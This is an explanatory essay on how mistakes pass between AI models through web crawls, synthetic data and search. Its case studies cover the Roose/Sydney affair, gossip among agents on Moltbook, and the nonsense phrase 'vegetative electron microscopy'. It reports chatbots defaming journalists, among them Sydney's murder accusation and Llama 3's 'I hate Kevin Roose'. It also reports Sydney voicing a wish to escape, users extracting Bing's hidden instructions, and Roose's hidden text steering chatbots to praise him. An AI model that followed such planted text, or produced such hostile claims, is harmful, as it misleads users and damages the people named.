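# How AI systems pass mistakes to one another through the text they learn from

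## How one model's text reaches another

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and it acquires this ability from text: developers feed it a very large collection of writing and adjust it until it predicts that writing well. Until about 2022, people had written nearly all of that collection. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022, have since filled a good part of the web with their own prose, and developers who gather web pages for the next model gather that prose too. One system's mistake can then become part of what another system learns. In the simplest case it goes like this:

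1. A program that summarises old documents reads the year 1871 on a scanned page as 1877.
2. A website publishes the summary, in which a certain bridge now opens in 1877.
3. A second model learns the wrong year from the website, or finds the page in a search and cites it.

Nobody in this chain meant to mislead anyone. Whether the second model learns 1877 depends largely on the other text it was trained on.

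### Predicting the next token

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) calls the resulting model "essentially a massive token prediction machine".

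The training procedure scores the predictions with a number called the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual token | the tokens before it)

or, in words, the average of minus log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. After each batch of text the procedure shifts the model's internal numbers, its weights, a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

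Suppose now that the whole collection consists of ten sentences about the bridge. All ten begin "The bridge opened in"; seven go on with 1871 and three with 1877. (Treat each year as one token.) The opening words are the same every time, so they give no hint of which year is coming. The model has to settle on one probability q for 1871, which leaves 1 − q for 1877, and its average loss on the year is

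−(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)).

The loss is smallest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7 and a loss of about 0.61. Splitting the probability evenly would give a loss of 0.69. Putting 99% on 1871 would raise it to 1.39, because the three sentences with 1877 would each have a high loss. The model does best by reproducing the proportions of the text. Only the counts enter the sum, so the result would be the same if the bridge had really opened in 1877.

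The dependence on counts also appears in real collections, which are far messier. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares how often facts occur in the OLMo model's pretraining text with how reliably the model recalls them at six points during training. The model was more likely to get a fact right if it occurred more often, and this pattern appeared early.

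The effect of mistakes in training text may depend on whether they agree with each other, as well as on how many there are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models trained on contradictory answers still tend to favour the correct one. Arithmetic may explain part of this. If half of the documents contain the right answer and the other half are spread evenly over N different wrong ones, a model that copies frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one only 0.5/N. The right answer is therefore more likely than any single wrong one whenever N is 2 or more. Mistakes that people make separately often differ in this way, but a mistake that passes from model to model is more likely to keep the same form, so each copy makes the same wrong answer more frequent.

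### The three routes

A **web crawl** is an automated copy of many web pages. The best-known supplier is Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has given its archive away since 2008. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 64% of them used some filtered version of the archive. More than 80% of the tokens in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it. The popular filters mostly remove pornography and leftover page text such as menus, so they don't catch a wrong date in a well-written article.

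This is the slow route. Common Crawl completes a crawl roughly once a month, according to Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, but developers must then filter the text, train a model and release it, which usually takes months and can take more than a year. Many developers also reuse filtered versions of crawls that others published years earlier, so an old mistake can enter a new model long after its source has gone.

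This route is also the hardest to clean up. Correcting the web page does not change a model that has already trained on the old version, and the old snapshot stays in the archive unless Common Crawl removes it. Publishers can request removal, and Baack notes that the New York Times pushed Common Crawl to remove its articles. The developer can delete the passage from the training data and train the model again, but hardly anyone would do that to fix one date. It is more realistic to train the existing model further on the correct answer or wait for the next model.

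**Synthetic data.** Developers also train models on purpose on text generated by other models, called synthetic data. In distillation, one form of this practice, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, which is often larger. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text, using the same next-token loss as before, or directly from the teacher's probabilities. In the second case, if the teacher assigns 1877 a probability of 0.3, the student's target for 1877 is also 0.3.

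A mistake can pass this way as soon as the student starts training, perhaps within days, because no crawler has to find the text first. Removing the mistake is easier in one respect, because the developer normally knows which model wrote the data and can throw out the bad part. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a student that has already been trained needs retraining like any other model.

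Some synthetic text enters training data without anyone deciding to use it. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* describes an early case in which researchers at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne paid online workers to summarise medical abstracts. About a third of the summaries showed signs of ChatGPT use. The sample was only 46 responses, but developers buy training data from the same kind of workforce.

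**Retrieval.** A chatbot can run a search while it is answering, and the software gives the model the pages it finds along with the question, without changing the model's weights. A mistake can pass to the model as soon as the search engine lists the page, which may be the day the page is published. The mistake can also disappear quickly. Once the owner corrects the page and the search engine picks up the change, later answers no longer draw on the wrong version, although copies on other sites remain.

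Studies disagree about how often searches turn up machine-written pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) analyzed the results of 10,000 how-to queries sent to Bing between February and August 2025. Of the sites that the team could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of machine text, and for about two-thirds of the queries the first 20 results included at least one such site. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, reports that primarily machine-written articles largely fail to appear in Google and ChatGPT. Both findings may be right, since they concern different search services and the Bing figure covers only the 18,169 sites, out of 59,046, that had enough readable prose. Even if machine-written pages are rare in search results, a chatbot that reads only a few results can pick up a mistake from a single bad page.

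### How a mistake starts, and whether it grows

If 1877 is the mistake in the earlier ten sentences, a model that has learned the proportions and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will write 1877 about three times in ten. Such copying reproduces the error at about the rate at which it appeared in the training text.

Chatbot software can also be set to choose the most probable token every time. The model then always answers 1871, and the mistake disappears from its output. If seven of the ten sentences had contained the mistake, the same setting would have raised the error rate from 70% to 100%, and a second model trained on those answers would have had no examples of the right year among them. This is amplification, where an error becomes more frequent or more extreme downstream than it was upstream. To show it, a researcher needs the error rate before and after. Finding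 the same error in two systems is not enough, because one may have copied it from the other or both may have learned it from the same bad page.

Errors can also multiply outside the models. He and Govindan found that many of the sites filled with machine-generated text share an owner, so an error in one owner's software could appear in several seemingly separate sources.

The original mistake can be a misreading or an invention. A misreading can be checked against its source, so anyone who suspects the year 1877 can go back to the scanned page. An invention, which the field calls a hallucination, is a plausible statement that has no source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that pretraining leads to some inventions even if every training sentence is true. A model could avoid all error by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting a training document at random, but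 pretraining aims to fit the distribution of the training text, and neither behavior would do that.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must hallucinate at a rate close to the "missing mass", the share of probability that belongs to facts absent from the training text. If about 5% of what new documents assert falls outside the training text, about 5% of the model's output will be invented. *Innovation* (2026) restates the theorem, which depends on simplifying assumptions, chiefly that true facts are rare among all the statements that could pass for facts.

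Some of the false claims that AI models make up get published. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) report in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that 41% of the newspaper articles their detector labelled as AI-generated contained hallucinations, and that these articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain them as articles labelled human-written.

A planted falsehood differs from both in that somebody wrote it for others to pick up, whether to deceive or to run a test. That intent matters a good deal when working out what happened and who should fix it, but the training loss is computed the same way as for any other sentence.

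### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of how much of the web was written by AI models range from 9% to 50%. Much of the spread comes from whether researchers counted all pages or only new ones, and single pages or whole sites. The rest comes from the detectors, programs that use a text's wording to predict whether a model wrote it. A detector can flag human writing (a false positive) or miss machine writing (a false negative).

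*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful estimate for the whole stock of web pages. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. Their main detector, Open Pangram, is error-prone. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when the web held hardly any machine text. In tests, it caught about 72% of fully machine-written English text but only 36% of such text in other languages. The researchers measured these error rates, added a second detector for English, and corrected the estimate with a statistical model.

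In the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector and the same archive a month earlier and found 10%. They counted only English pages, for which Visokay and colleagues found 33%, so the disagreement is larger than it first looks. Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages, using a setting that flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If that setting also catches 72% of machine text, correcting for false positives and missed machine text would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and used a different cut-off for the detector, which may explain some of the remaining difference. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the evidence supports little more than a range of a tenth to a third of English pages.

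New text is a different matter, and there the shares are higher.

- Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, took monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive and classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Their detector, the commercial Pangram v3, made no errors on texts of more than 50 words in their own tests, which used only 20 human and 20 machine samples per length group.
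- Pew also gets 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date at all.
- Graphite found that 49.9% of new English articles in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily machine-written, a share that had barely moved for five quarters. It averaged three detectors on 55,400 articles, with false positives between 1.4% and 1.8% and average false negatives below 2%. Its earlier study had used a single detector with 4.2% false positives, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported, and had come out 3.3 percentage points higher.

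He and Govindan's team classified whole websites, judging each by 15 pages. They found that 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl between January and July 2026 were mostly machine text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites and missed about 2% of machine-written test sites. It misses more of the newest models' text, so the team treats 20.9% as a lower bound.

American newspapers contain relatively little machine-written text. Russell and colleagues ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through the detector Pangram, which flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly machine-written. Pangram's developer reports a false positive rate of about 0.001% on news, and an outside test found 0.08%.

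None of these figures is an error rate. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from their samples and found no significant link between a month's share of AI text and its share of false claims (a correlation of −0.19, p = 0.27). That is hard to reconcile with the 41% from the newspapers, but a comparison of about thirty monthly averages could easily miss a difference that shows up when researchers compare flagged articles with human-written ones directly.

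## The chatbots that turned against a reporter

In August 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, reported that several companies' chatbots had been giving oddly hostile answers about him. Eighteen months earlier he had published a conversation with a Microsoft chatbot, and Microsoft had then restricted the chatbot. He thought newer models had learned from the coverage to treat him as an enemy. In *AI Gossip* (2025), the philosophers Krueger and Osler used the affair as their main example of chatbots gossiping with one another. Nobody seems to have established that one chatbot learned the hostility from another, and most of the affair has simpler explanations.

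### From Bing to Llama 3

Microsoft announced its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. In *Notes from Bing Chat*, the software developer Simon Willison gives an almost daily account of the trouble that followed. By 10 February, users had got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, including its internal codename, Sydney. Roose's article came out on 16 February, after a two-hour conversation with the chatbot. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved Roose, who it claimed was "not happily married". The Times put the exchange on its front page.

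Microsoft soon added safeguards, and within a few weeks users could no longer bring up the Sydney persona. Journalists often told the reporter's encounter with Sydney and the persona's disappearance as one story. Gizmodo's *Mourn the Death of Sydney, Microsoft’s Lobotomized AI*, for example, covers the reporter and his wife and then the chatbot's "death" within a few lines.

Over the following months, readers sent Roose screenshots of what other chatbots wrote about him. Many answers began with plain facts, such as where he works, and then turned critical. Google's Gemini wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". The harshest answer came from a version of Llama 3, a Meta model unconnected to Bing and released more than a year after Sydney. When a user asked, "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?", the model produced several bitter paragraphs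 that described Roose as having made Sydney feel special and then manipulated it. The answer ended with "I hate Kevin Roose."

In the passage of his article that Longreads reprints, Roose explains that AI systems "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot" and so saw him as a threat. The coverage did connect his name with the end of Sydney. The supposed mistake would be to infer from that connection that he had wronged the chatbot, or that other chatbots have a reason to dislike him.

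A court reporter named Martin Bernklau had a similar experience. Microsoft's Copilot accused him of crimes he had spent years reporting on, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. His name and the crimes presumably appeared in the same articles, and the software wrongly connected them, so the error can be explained without a second chatbot. His case is much easier to judge than Roose's because the accusation is false as a matter of record, while nobody can check the statement "I hate Kevin Roose" against a source.

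### The argument that chatbots gossip

Krueger and Osler don't think that chatbots have feelings or motives. They argue that some chatbot output has the structure of gossip, and that this matters because gossip damages people's standing with others. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Gossip needs a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject.
2. It goes beyond common knowledge, and it judges the subject, usually badly, against some norm.
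3. It feels private, as if the speaker had picked it out for this hearer.
4. A chatbot that answers a user's question about Roose with remarks on his honesty meets these conditions.
5. Text from one chatbot can also flow into the training data of another, which then takes the hearer's place.
6. People stop believing gossip, and start doubting the gossiper, when a story gets too implausible. No listener of that kind stands between two chatbots, so the story can spread and grow unchecked. Krueger and Osler call such gossip "feral".

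The third premise fits machines badly. A chatbot's answer isn't very private, since anyone who types the same question may get much the same one. Krueger and Osler reply that companies design chatbots to feel personal, with a chatty tone and a memory of earlier conversations. That is a fair reply when a person is reading, but they concede that between two machines nobody is there to feel anything. They keep the word "gossip" because of the other resemblances, though they accept that a critic might prefer "slander" or "bad mouthing". They want the term to draw attention to harms such as lost jobs and public shame.

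I don't think much hangs on the word either way.

The fifth and sixth premises matter more because together they predict amplification, meaning that a judgment should get harsher as it passes from model to model. Krueger and Osler offer Roose's case as an example, but they have no earlier and later answers to compare. The screenshots show hostile text from several models, but they don't show which model came first or whether any of them had learned from another. Krueger and Osler are fairly careful here, writing that such gossip can "potentially inflict significant harms". The University of Exeter's press release, *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, omits "potentially" from that claim.

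### Whether people said it first

People accused Roose of both manipulation and sensationalism in February 2023. Krueger and Osler write that the chatbots don't appear to have taken these charges from human conversations, because no one else had been making them. If that were right, other chatbots would be an obvious possible source, but the evidence for a machine source depends on that supposed absence of human accusations.

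The week after the article appeared, the technology publication Pirate Wires called it "dishonest in its framing and execution". Pirate Wires accused Roose of setting out to terrify his readers and went through the transcript to show how his questions steered the chatbot towards frightening answers. Zvi Mowshowitz's roundup of the Bing affair, *AI #1*, has a section headed "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". That heading makes the manipulation charge almost word for word, and it was on the web more than a year before Llama 3 came out. Unkind writing about Roose continued, with Defector attacking his credulity around the time of OpenAI's voice demonstrations in May 2024. The first Llama 3 models came out too early to have learned from that piece, but a chatbot with web search could find it.

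Some of Llama 3's description of the conversation is also defensible. The model listed flattery, sympathy and threats among Roose's methods. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints long stretches of the transcript, in which Roose asks the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible" and suggests that he might be able to help. When it complies, he says he feels good about it, praises it for being honest and vulnerable, and asks it to keep going. These passages contain flattery and sympathy, but no threats. Whether a journalist should test a product this way is a matter of opinion, and a model that repeats one side of a dispute has not necessarily misread anything.

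Roose's own theory doesn't require chatbots to learn from chatbots either. He supposes that developers scraped the stories about his experience, which people wrote. The Times did also publish Sydney's own words, in the full conversation of some 10,000 words. But Sydney declares its love for Roose in that text, so a model that copied what it said about him ought to have been affectionate.

The best candidate for an accusation that began with a chatbot is about the Associated Press. In February 2023 the agency asked Bing's chatbot about its own behavior, and the reply included a request not to "cherry-pick the negative examples or sensationalize the issues" (quoted in Willison, 2023). This complaint was in print early enough for later models to learn from it, but its target would have had to change from the Associated Press to Roose.

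Bjarnason, in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*, argues instead that chatbots produce hostile text about Roose because people on the internet write it. He overstates his case when he calls this the most common response to the name, since he didn't count responses. The existence of human critics doesn't prove that Gemini or Llama 3 learned from them, but it leaves no reason to assume that they couldn't have.

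Roose says that AI researchers he spoke to, some of whom had worked on Bing, supported his theory. Their view was an informed guess. Researcher Mark Riedl told him that text a model memorizes is "memorialized in the language model", according to a write-up of The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024). That explains in general how a model can pick up answers from its training text. To show that this happened here, someone would have to find the relevant passages in the training text of Gemini or Llama 3, which Google and Meta have not released, and ideally train a copy of the model without those passages.

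### Leading questions, role-play and search

Screenshots are a poor guide to how chatbots usually answered questions about Roose. Readers send a columnist the strange answers, not the dull ones, so the number of friendly answers is unknown. Chatbots also choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce a kind answer once and a cruel one another time.

The wording of the question matters too. "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" calls for a feeling, and "these days" suggests a shared past. McGregor compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever premise their partner introduces and build on it. In the original Bing conversation, for example, Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the hidden part of a personality, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It replied that it was just a chat mode and might not have one. It wrote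 "I want to be free" only after he asked it to imagine one anyway.

Llama 3 may have done something similar, taking Sydney's side because the question seemed to call for it. Even if it was role-playing, it would have needed to learn the Sydney story somewhere, possibly from its training text. But a model that plays an aggrieved chatbot on request may give an ordinary reply when someone asks for Roose's biography, so the answer may not show how the model responds to questions about him in general. Anyone can also download Llama 3 and run it with hidden instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the model was responding to.

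Search is the other possibility, and there are good precedents for it from Bing itself. According to the hidden instructions that McGregor reprints, Sydney's internal knowledge stopped at some point in 2021. Whatever it wrote about articles and posts from February 2023 had to come from search results or from the conversation. It still produced hostile text about people who had written about it:

- Marvin von Hagen, who had published its rules, got a reply describing him as a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Ben Thompson of Stratechery had tried to reproduce other users' exchanges by repeating their prompts, without success, until he followed up on von Hagen's case.
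- In an exchange reported in Futurism's *AskBing for a Friend*, the chatbot called another journalist "a liar and a fraud" and accused him of making it seem crazy and dangerous.
- It accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s, on tenuous or made-up evidence, according to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*.

All of this happened within days or weeks, too soon for a new model to have learned from the coverage. A chatbot that searched for Roose in 2024 would have found the coverage of Sydney and the attacks on him together. Those results would be enough to explain Gemini's rather mild remark, whether or not its training text also contributed.

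Roose's screenshots include no comparison that would separate these explanations, but a fairly simple experiment could provide one. A researcher could switch off a model's web search and ask it the same neutral question many times about Roose and about a dozen other technology columnists. If Roose still came off worse, the next step would be to repeat the test on models whose training text ended before February 2023.

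### The prize for orphanages on the moon

Roose then tried to improve his reputation. On the advice of AI experts, he added white text to his personal website that visitors couldn't see, along with coded instructions telling AI models to portray him favorably. Within days, chatbots were praising him. One answer that Bjarnason quotes begins "I love Kevin Roose!" Roose acknowledges that the change might have been a coincidence, and he had no control to rule that out.

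The hidden text also contained better evidence, a false claim that Roose had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. Probably nobody had written that anywhere else, so its appearance in a chatbot's answer would point to his website as the source. ChatGPT did mention the prize, and described it as humorous and untrue. This is the only link anyone traced in the affair, and it runs from a person's web page to a chatbot. The speed with which the claim appeared suggests that ChatGPT retrieved the page rather than learned from it in training.

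The test doesn't show where the earlier hostility came from. If new text on one website could reverse the answers, the old answers may also have depended on pages the software found. But the flattering text may instead have outweighed a hostile tendency that the models had learned in training and still had.

ChatGPT read the false claim and marked it as false, which counts against Krueger and Osler's premise that a machine never checks whether a story is plausible. But the claim was absurd, and The Decoder suspects that a less obvious falsehood might have got through, as some planted pages have. The premise is stronger for pretraining, where the loss doesn't measure whether text is true. A model that reads a page while answering can at least compare it with what it learned earlier.

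### Sydney in later models

If models released after 2023 could imitate Sydney, that would support part of Roose's theory, namely that they had learned the Sydney story from the web. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, built a collection of texts that bears on this. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta to write a long fairy tale about two animals with a hidden meaning, such as the coexistence of humans and AI. Each model wrote under three different set-ups:

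- **Default:** no instructions beyond the request itself.
- **Classic Sydney:** the original Bing instructions, with all their rules.
- **Memetic Sydney:** only the words "You are Sydney".

The collection has 4,536 texts, one for each combination of 12 models, three personas, six topics and 21 pairs of animals. The paper lists only 11 models, but one entry combines the name Gemini 2.5 Pro with the identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it may represent two models. Some of the texts are refusals. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests made under the original Bing instructions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the story.

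The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, which Milička and Bednářová attributed to a badly chosen setting in Microsoft's software. They found the same habit in stories that current models wrote after being told "You are Sydney", although these models don't have the technical problem. In a story by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, a turtle and a hedgehog confess their weaknesses to each other in matching lists of short sentences.

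The paper gives only one passage and no counts, and many children's stories repeat themselves, so the repetition may not be a quirk that outlasted the original model. Milička and Bednářová say that they did not attempt a full analysis of style, and they leave open whether the personas differ from each other more than the models do. Their collection would allow a better test because it includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, older models related to those Microsoft used for the original Sydney. A researcher could check whether "You are Sydney" changes the newer models' stories more than the older models' stories. Trying an unrelated name would also help show whether any name makes the stories more repetitive.

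Milička and Bednářová state as fact that Sydney's texts entered the training data of later models. This is likely, given how many websites printed them, but the fairy tales can't establish it, and the researchers did not search any training data. They also note that there is a lot of commentary about Sydney, most of it written by people. A model could learn to play Sydney from that commentary alone. None of the fairy tales is about Roose, so they aren't evidence of whether the persona includes a grudge against him.

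### Gossip on a forum of AI agents

Krueger and Osler had only a handful of screenshots to argue from. Since January 2026, people have been able to watch AI systems talk about each other in large numbers on Moltbook, a discussion site modeled on Reddit. Its account holders are AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on their own. People may read the site, but the agents do the posting. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) compared Moltbook's first seven weeks with PTT, a decades-old online forum that is one of the largest in Taiwan.

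They counted a post as gossip if it judged a specific third party who was not taking part in the discussion. A language model, Claude Sonnet, applied this definition to 1,500 random posts from each site. In a second stage, they checked whether anyone disputed the judgment in the replies.

| | PTT (people) | Moltbook (AI agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts containing gossip, human celebrities left out | 13.8% | 2.3% of all posts; 5.3% of conversational posts |
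| Threads where the first reply disputes the judgment | 26.0% | 6.6% |
| Threads where any reply disputes it | 65.1% | 21.3% |
| Threads with no dispute after a first reply that agrees | 44.7% | 83.6% |

Agents gossiped 2.6 to 6 times less often than people did. The range is wide because more than half of the sampled Moltbook posts contained automated messages about crypto tokens, and excluding these narrows the gap. The agents gossiped mostly about other agents. Bare hearsay made up at most 1% of cases on both sites.

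The replies fit the "feral" argument better. Once an agent had passed judgment on somebody, other agents seldom objected. Among threads with at least three usable replies, 27.8% on Moltbook contained a challenge, compared with 65.5% on PTT. Moltbook's short threads leave less room for an argument to start, but they don't explain the difference, because this comparison excludes the shortest ones.

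The agents' 21.3% comes from a small sample, 13 of 61 threads. Almost half of the coded Moltbook replies were spam, advertisements or deleted comments, which fits Willison's description of most of the site's content as "complete slop". Language models did all the coding, and some of the agents may run on the same family of models, so both could have the same blind spots. After Hua and colleagues corrected the results using two human annotators' judgments, people's threads still contained challenges 1.5 to 3.6 times as often as agents' threads. The difference per reply was less certain and could disappear.

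The two sites also differ in ways unrelated to who is posting. Moltbook is in English and PTT in Mandarin, and the comparison covers seven weeks of a new site and twenty years of an established one. Perhaps members of a young community don't yet know each other well enough to disagree. Hua and colleagues found no sign of this on PTT, where the share of challenges stayed flat from 2013 to 2023, but data from those years can't show how members behaved when the forum was new.

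A lack of objections also doesn't mean that a false story is spreading, since some of the judgments may have been correct. Agents backed up their criticism of other agents with quotations, logs or other documents in 36.8% of cases. The figure for PTT was 8.7%, but nearly all of those posts were about partners and exes, where few people have documents to show. The study did not check whether the judgments were true or whether they grew harsher from one reply to the next, which is the kind of exaggeration "feral" gossip is supposed to produce. The agents were also replying to posts in front of them, which is different from a later model learning those opinions in training.

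## A nonsense phrase from a misread page

A phrase that nobody would write on purpose is easier to trace than the hostility towards Roose, which plenty of people could have expressed. "Vegetative electron microscopy" has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers, although there is no such technique. The real one is scanning electron microscopy, which makes an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across a sample. "Vegetative" describes plants, or bacteria that are growing rather than forming spores, so it makes no sense as a kind of microscopy.

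According to the usual account, software garbled an old journal page, language models learned the garbled phrase, and researchers who wrote with chatbots put it into their papers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. In the table, "documented" means somebody has shown the printed page or the model's output, and "inferred" means the claim is a plausible explanation of the evidence.

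| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| In a 1959 article, "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" stand side by side in neighbouring columns | Documented |
| Software joined them into one phrase | Inferred, with good evidence |
| Iranian papers printed the phrase in 2017 and 2019 | Documented |
| Those papers got it from a one-dot error in Persian | Inferred, with good evidence |
| GPT-3 and some later models produce the phrase | Documented |
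| GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl | Inferred |
| Authors in the 2020s took it from a chatbot | Unknown |

### How it came to light

In November 2022 a Russian chemist commented on an odd phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater. He posted the comment on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, and also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who looks for fraudulent research. Magazinov searched Google Scholar and found more papers with the phrase, most by authors from Iran. The Retraction Watch article *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* brought the story to a wide audience on 10 February 2025.

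Fraud hunters call such a phrase a fingerprint because it suggests that a paper came from a paper mill, a business that sells finished papers or places on their author lists. Nicholas Wise of the University of Cambridge matched the wastewater paper to a Persian advertisement, posted on Telegram in 2022, that offered authorship for sale.

*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar on 15 April 2025. The true number may be slightly different, since a reader of Retraction Watch noticed that a search for the phrase also brings up the 1959 article. Another figure in circulation, 78, is the number of papers flagged in a single journal by the Problematic Paper Screener, a program that searches for many kinds of suspicious wording. It can't be a count of this phrase, because all of Google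 Scholar had only 22.

Publishers have publicly dealt with at least three of the papers:

- Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024. It cited compromised peer review and irrelevant references as well as nonstandard phrases, so the microscopy was at most part of the reason. Snoswell and colleagues describe the retraction as contested.
- MDPI corrected a paper that shared an author with the wastewater paper. The correction changed "vegetative" to "scanning" and removed irrelevant citations.
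- Elsevier first defended the phrase in a paper from February 2024 and later corrected it.

Elsevier said in its defence that the editor-in-chief read the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and was content with it. The paper's senior author was an editor at the journal, *Industrial Crops and Products*. Magazinov objected that the sample was cellulose made by bacteria, which is not really a vegetative structure.

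A bigger problem with the editor's defence is that the phrase wrongly describes somebody else's experiment. A commenter on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the language blog Language Hat, read the paper and found that it was a literature review. The sentence with the phrase summarises a 2011 study, and another commenter pointed out that this study had used scanning electron microscopy. Elsevier had issued its correction by mid-April 2025.

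### Two errors that produce the same words

The 1959 article appeared in *Bacteriological Reviews*, a journal printed in two columns. In the left column, the phrase "vegetative cell wall" is split across two lines, with "vegetative" at the end of the first. Directly across from "vegetative", the right column has the words "electron microscopy", from a different sentence.

To make an old page searchable, someone scans it and runs optical character recognition, software that turns the picture into text. If the software misses the gap between two columns, it reads straight across them. It can then join "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next, producing "vegetative electron microscopy".

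Magazinov offered this as a guess. Snoswell and colleagues at the Queensland University of Technology later found the same accident in a second 1950s article in the same journal and published excerpts from both scans.

A Reddit user offered a different explanation, which readers soon copied into the comments under the Retraction Watch article. The Persian words for "scanning" (روبشی, *robeshi*) and "vegetative" (رویشی, *royashi*) differ by one letter, which has one dot below it in "scanning" and two in "vegetative". The two letters are also next to each other on the standard Persian keyboard. An author could easily type the wrong one, and translation software would then translate the wrong word accurately into English. Retraction Watch took up this theory in a second article later that month.

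The translation error explains the papers better than the scan does. Most of them have Iranian authors, and some introduce the instrument as "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)", where the S can only stand for "scanning". MDPI's correction also shows that "scanning" was the intended word. Nothing on the 1959 page would lead anyone to confuse "vegetative" with "scanning", so if the scan were the only source, it would be a coincidence that the nonsense phrase repeatedly appears where "scanning electron microscope" belongs.

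This mistake is easy to make, so the phrase may have entered some of the 22 papers independently.

Commenters at Language Hat also discussed whether the two errors might have combined. Someone translating a Persian paper might have doubted the phrase, looked it up, found the badly scanned article in the search results and decided that the term was real. This is possible, but there is no evidence that it happened.

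### Dating the error by testing successive models

The scan matters more for the language models. Snoswell and colleagues tested whether the models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the two 1950s articles to continue. A passage about bacteria that stops at "vegetative", for example, would normally continue with "cell" or "cells". A model that continues with "electron microscopy" has probably learned from a version in which the columns ran together.

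The results depended on the model:

- GPT-2 and BERT, from 2019 and 2018, did not produce the phrase.
- GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently.
- A later version, GPT-3.5, strongly preferred it. Its 17 most likely completions of one passage all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.
- GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still produced it.

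If an older model doesn't know a phrase and a newer one does, the phrase probably entered the training text somewhere between the two. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the Queensland researchers, told Freethink in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* that this was how the team knew roughly when it had happened. This method doesn't date the phrase's first appearance online, and the garbled scan could have been on the web for years before OpenAI collected it.

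Comparing the training texts also suggests where the phrase came from. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI added a filtered version of Common Crawl, which supplied most of the model's training text. Snoswell and colleagues therefore call Common Crawl the "most likely vector". Many other developers use the same archive, which could explain why the phrase is also in Claude 3.5. Freethink notes that the team could identify Common Crawl as the likely source only because OpenAI had named it in its paper on GPT-3.

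But GPT-3 differed from the earlier models in more than its use of Common Crawl. Its training text also included two collections of books that OpenAI barely described, and these might have contained a scanned volume of an old journal. GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and larger models memorize more of the rare passages in their training text, so GPT-2 may have been trained on the phrase without memorizing it. The comparison with BERT is also awkward because its developers trained it to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text.

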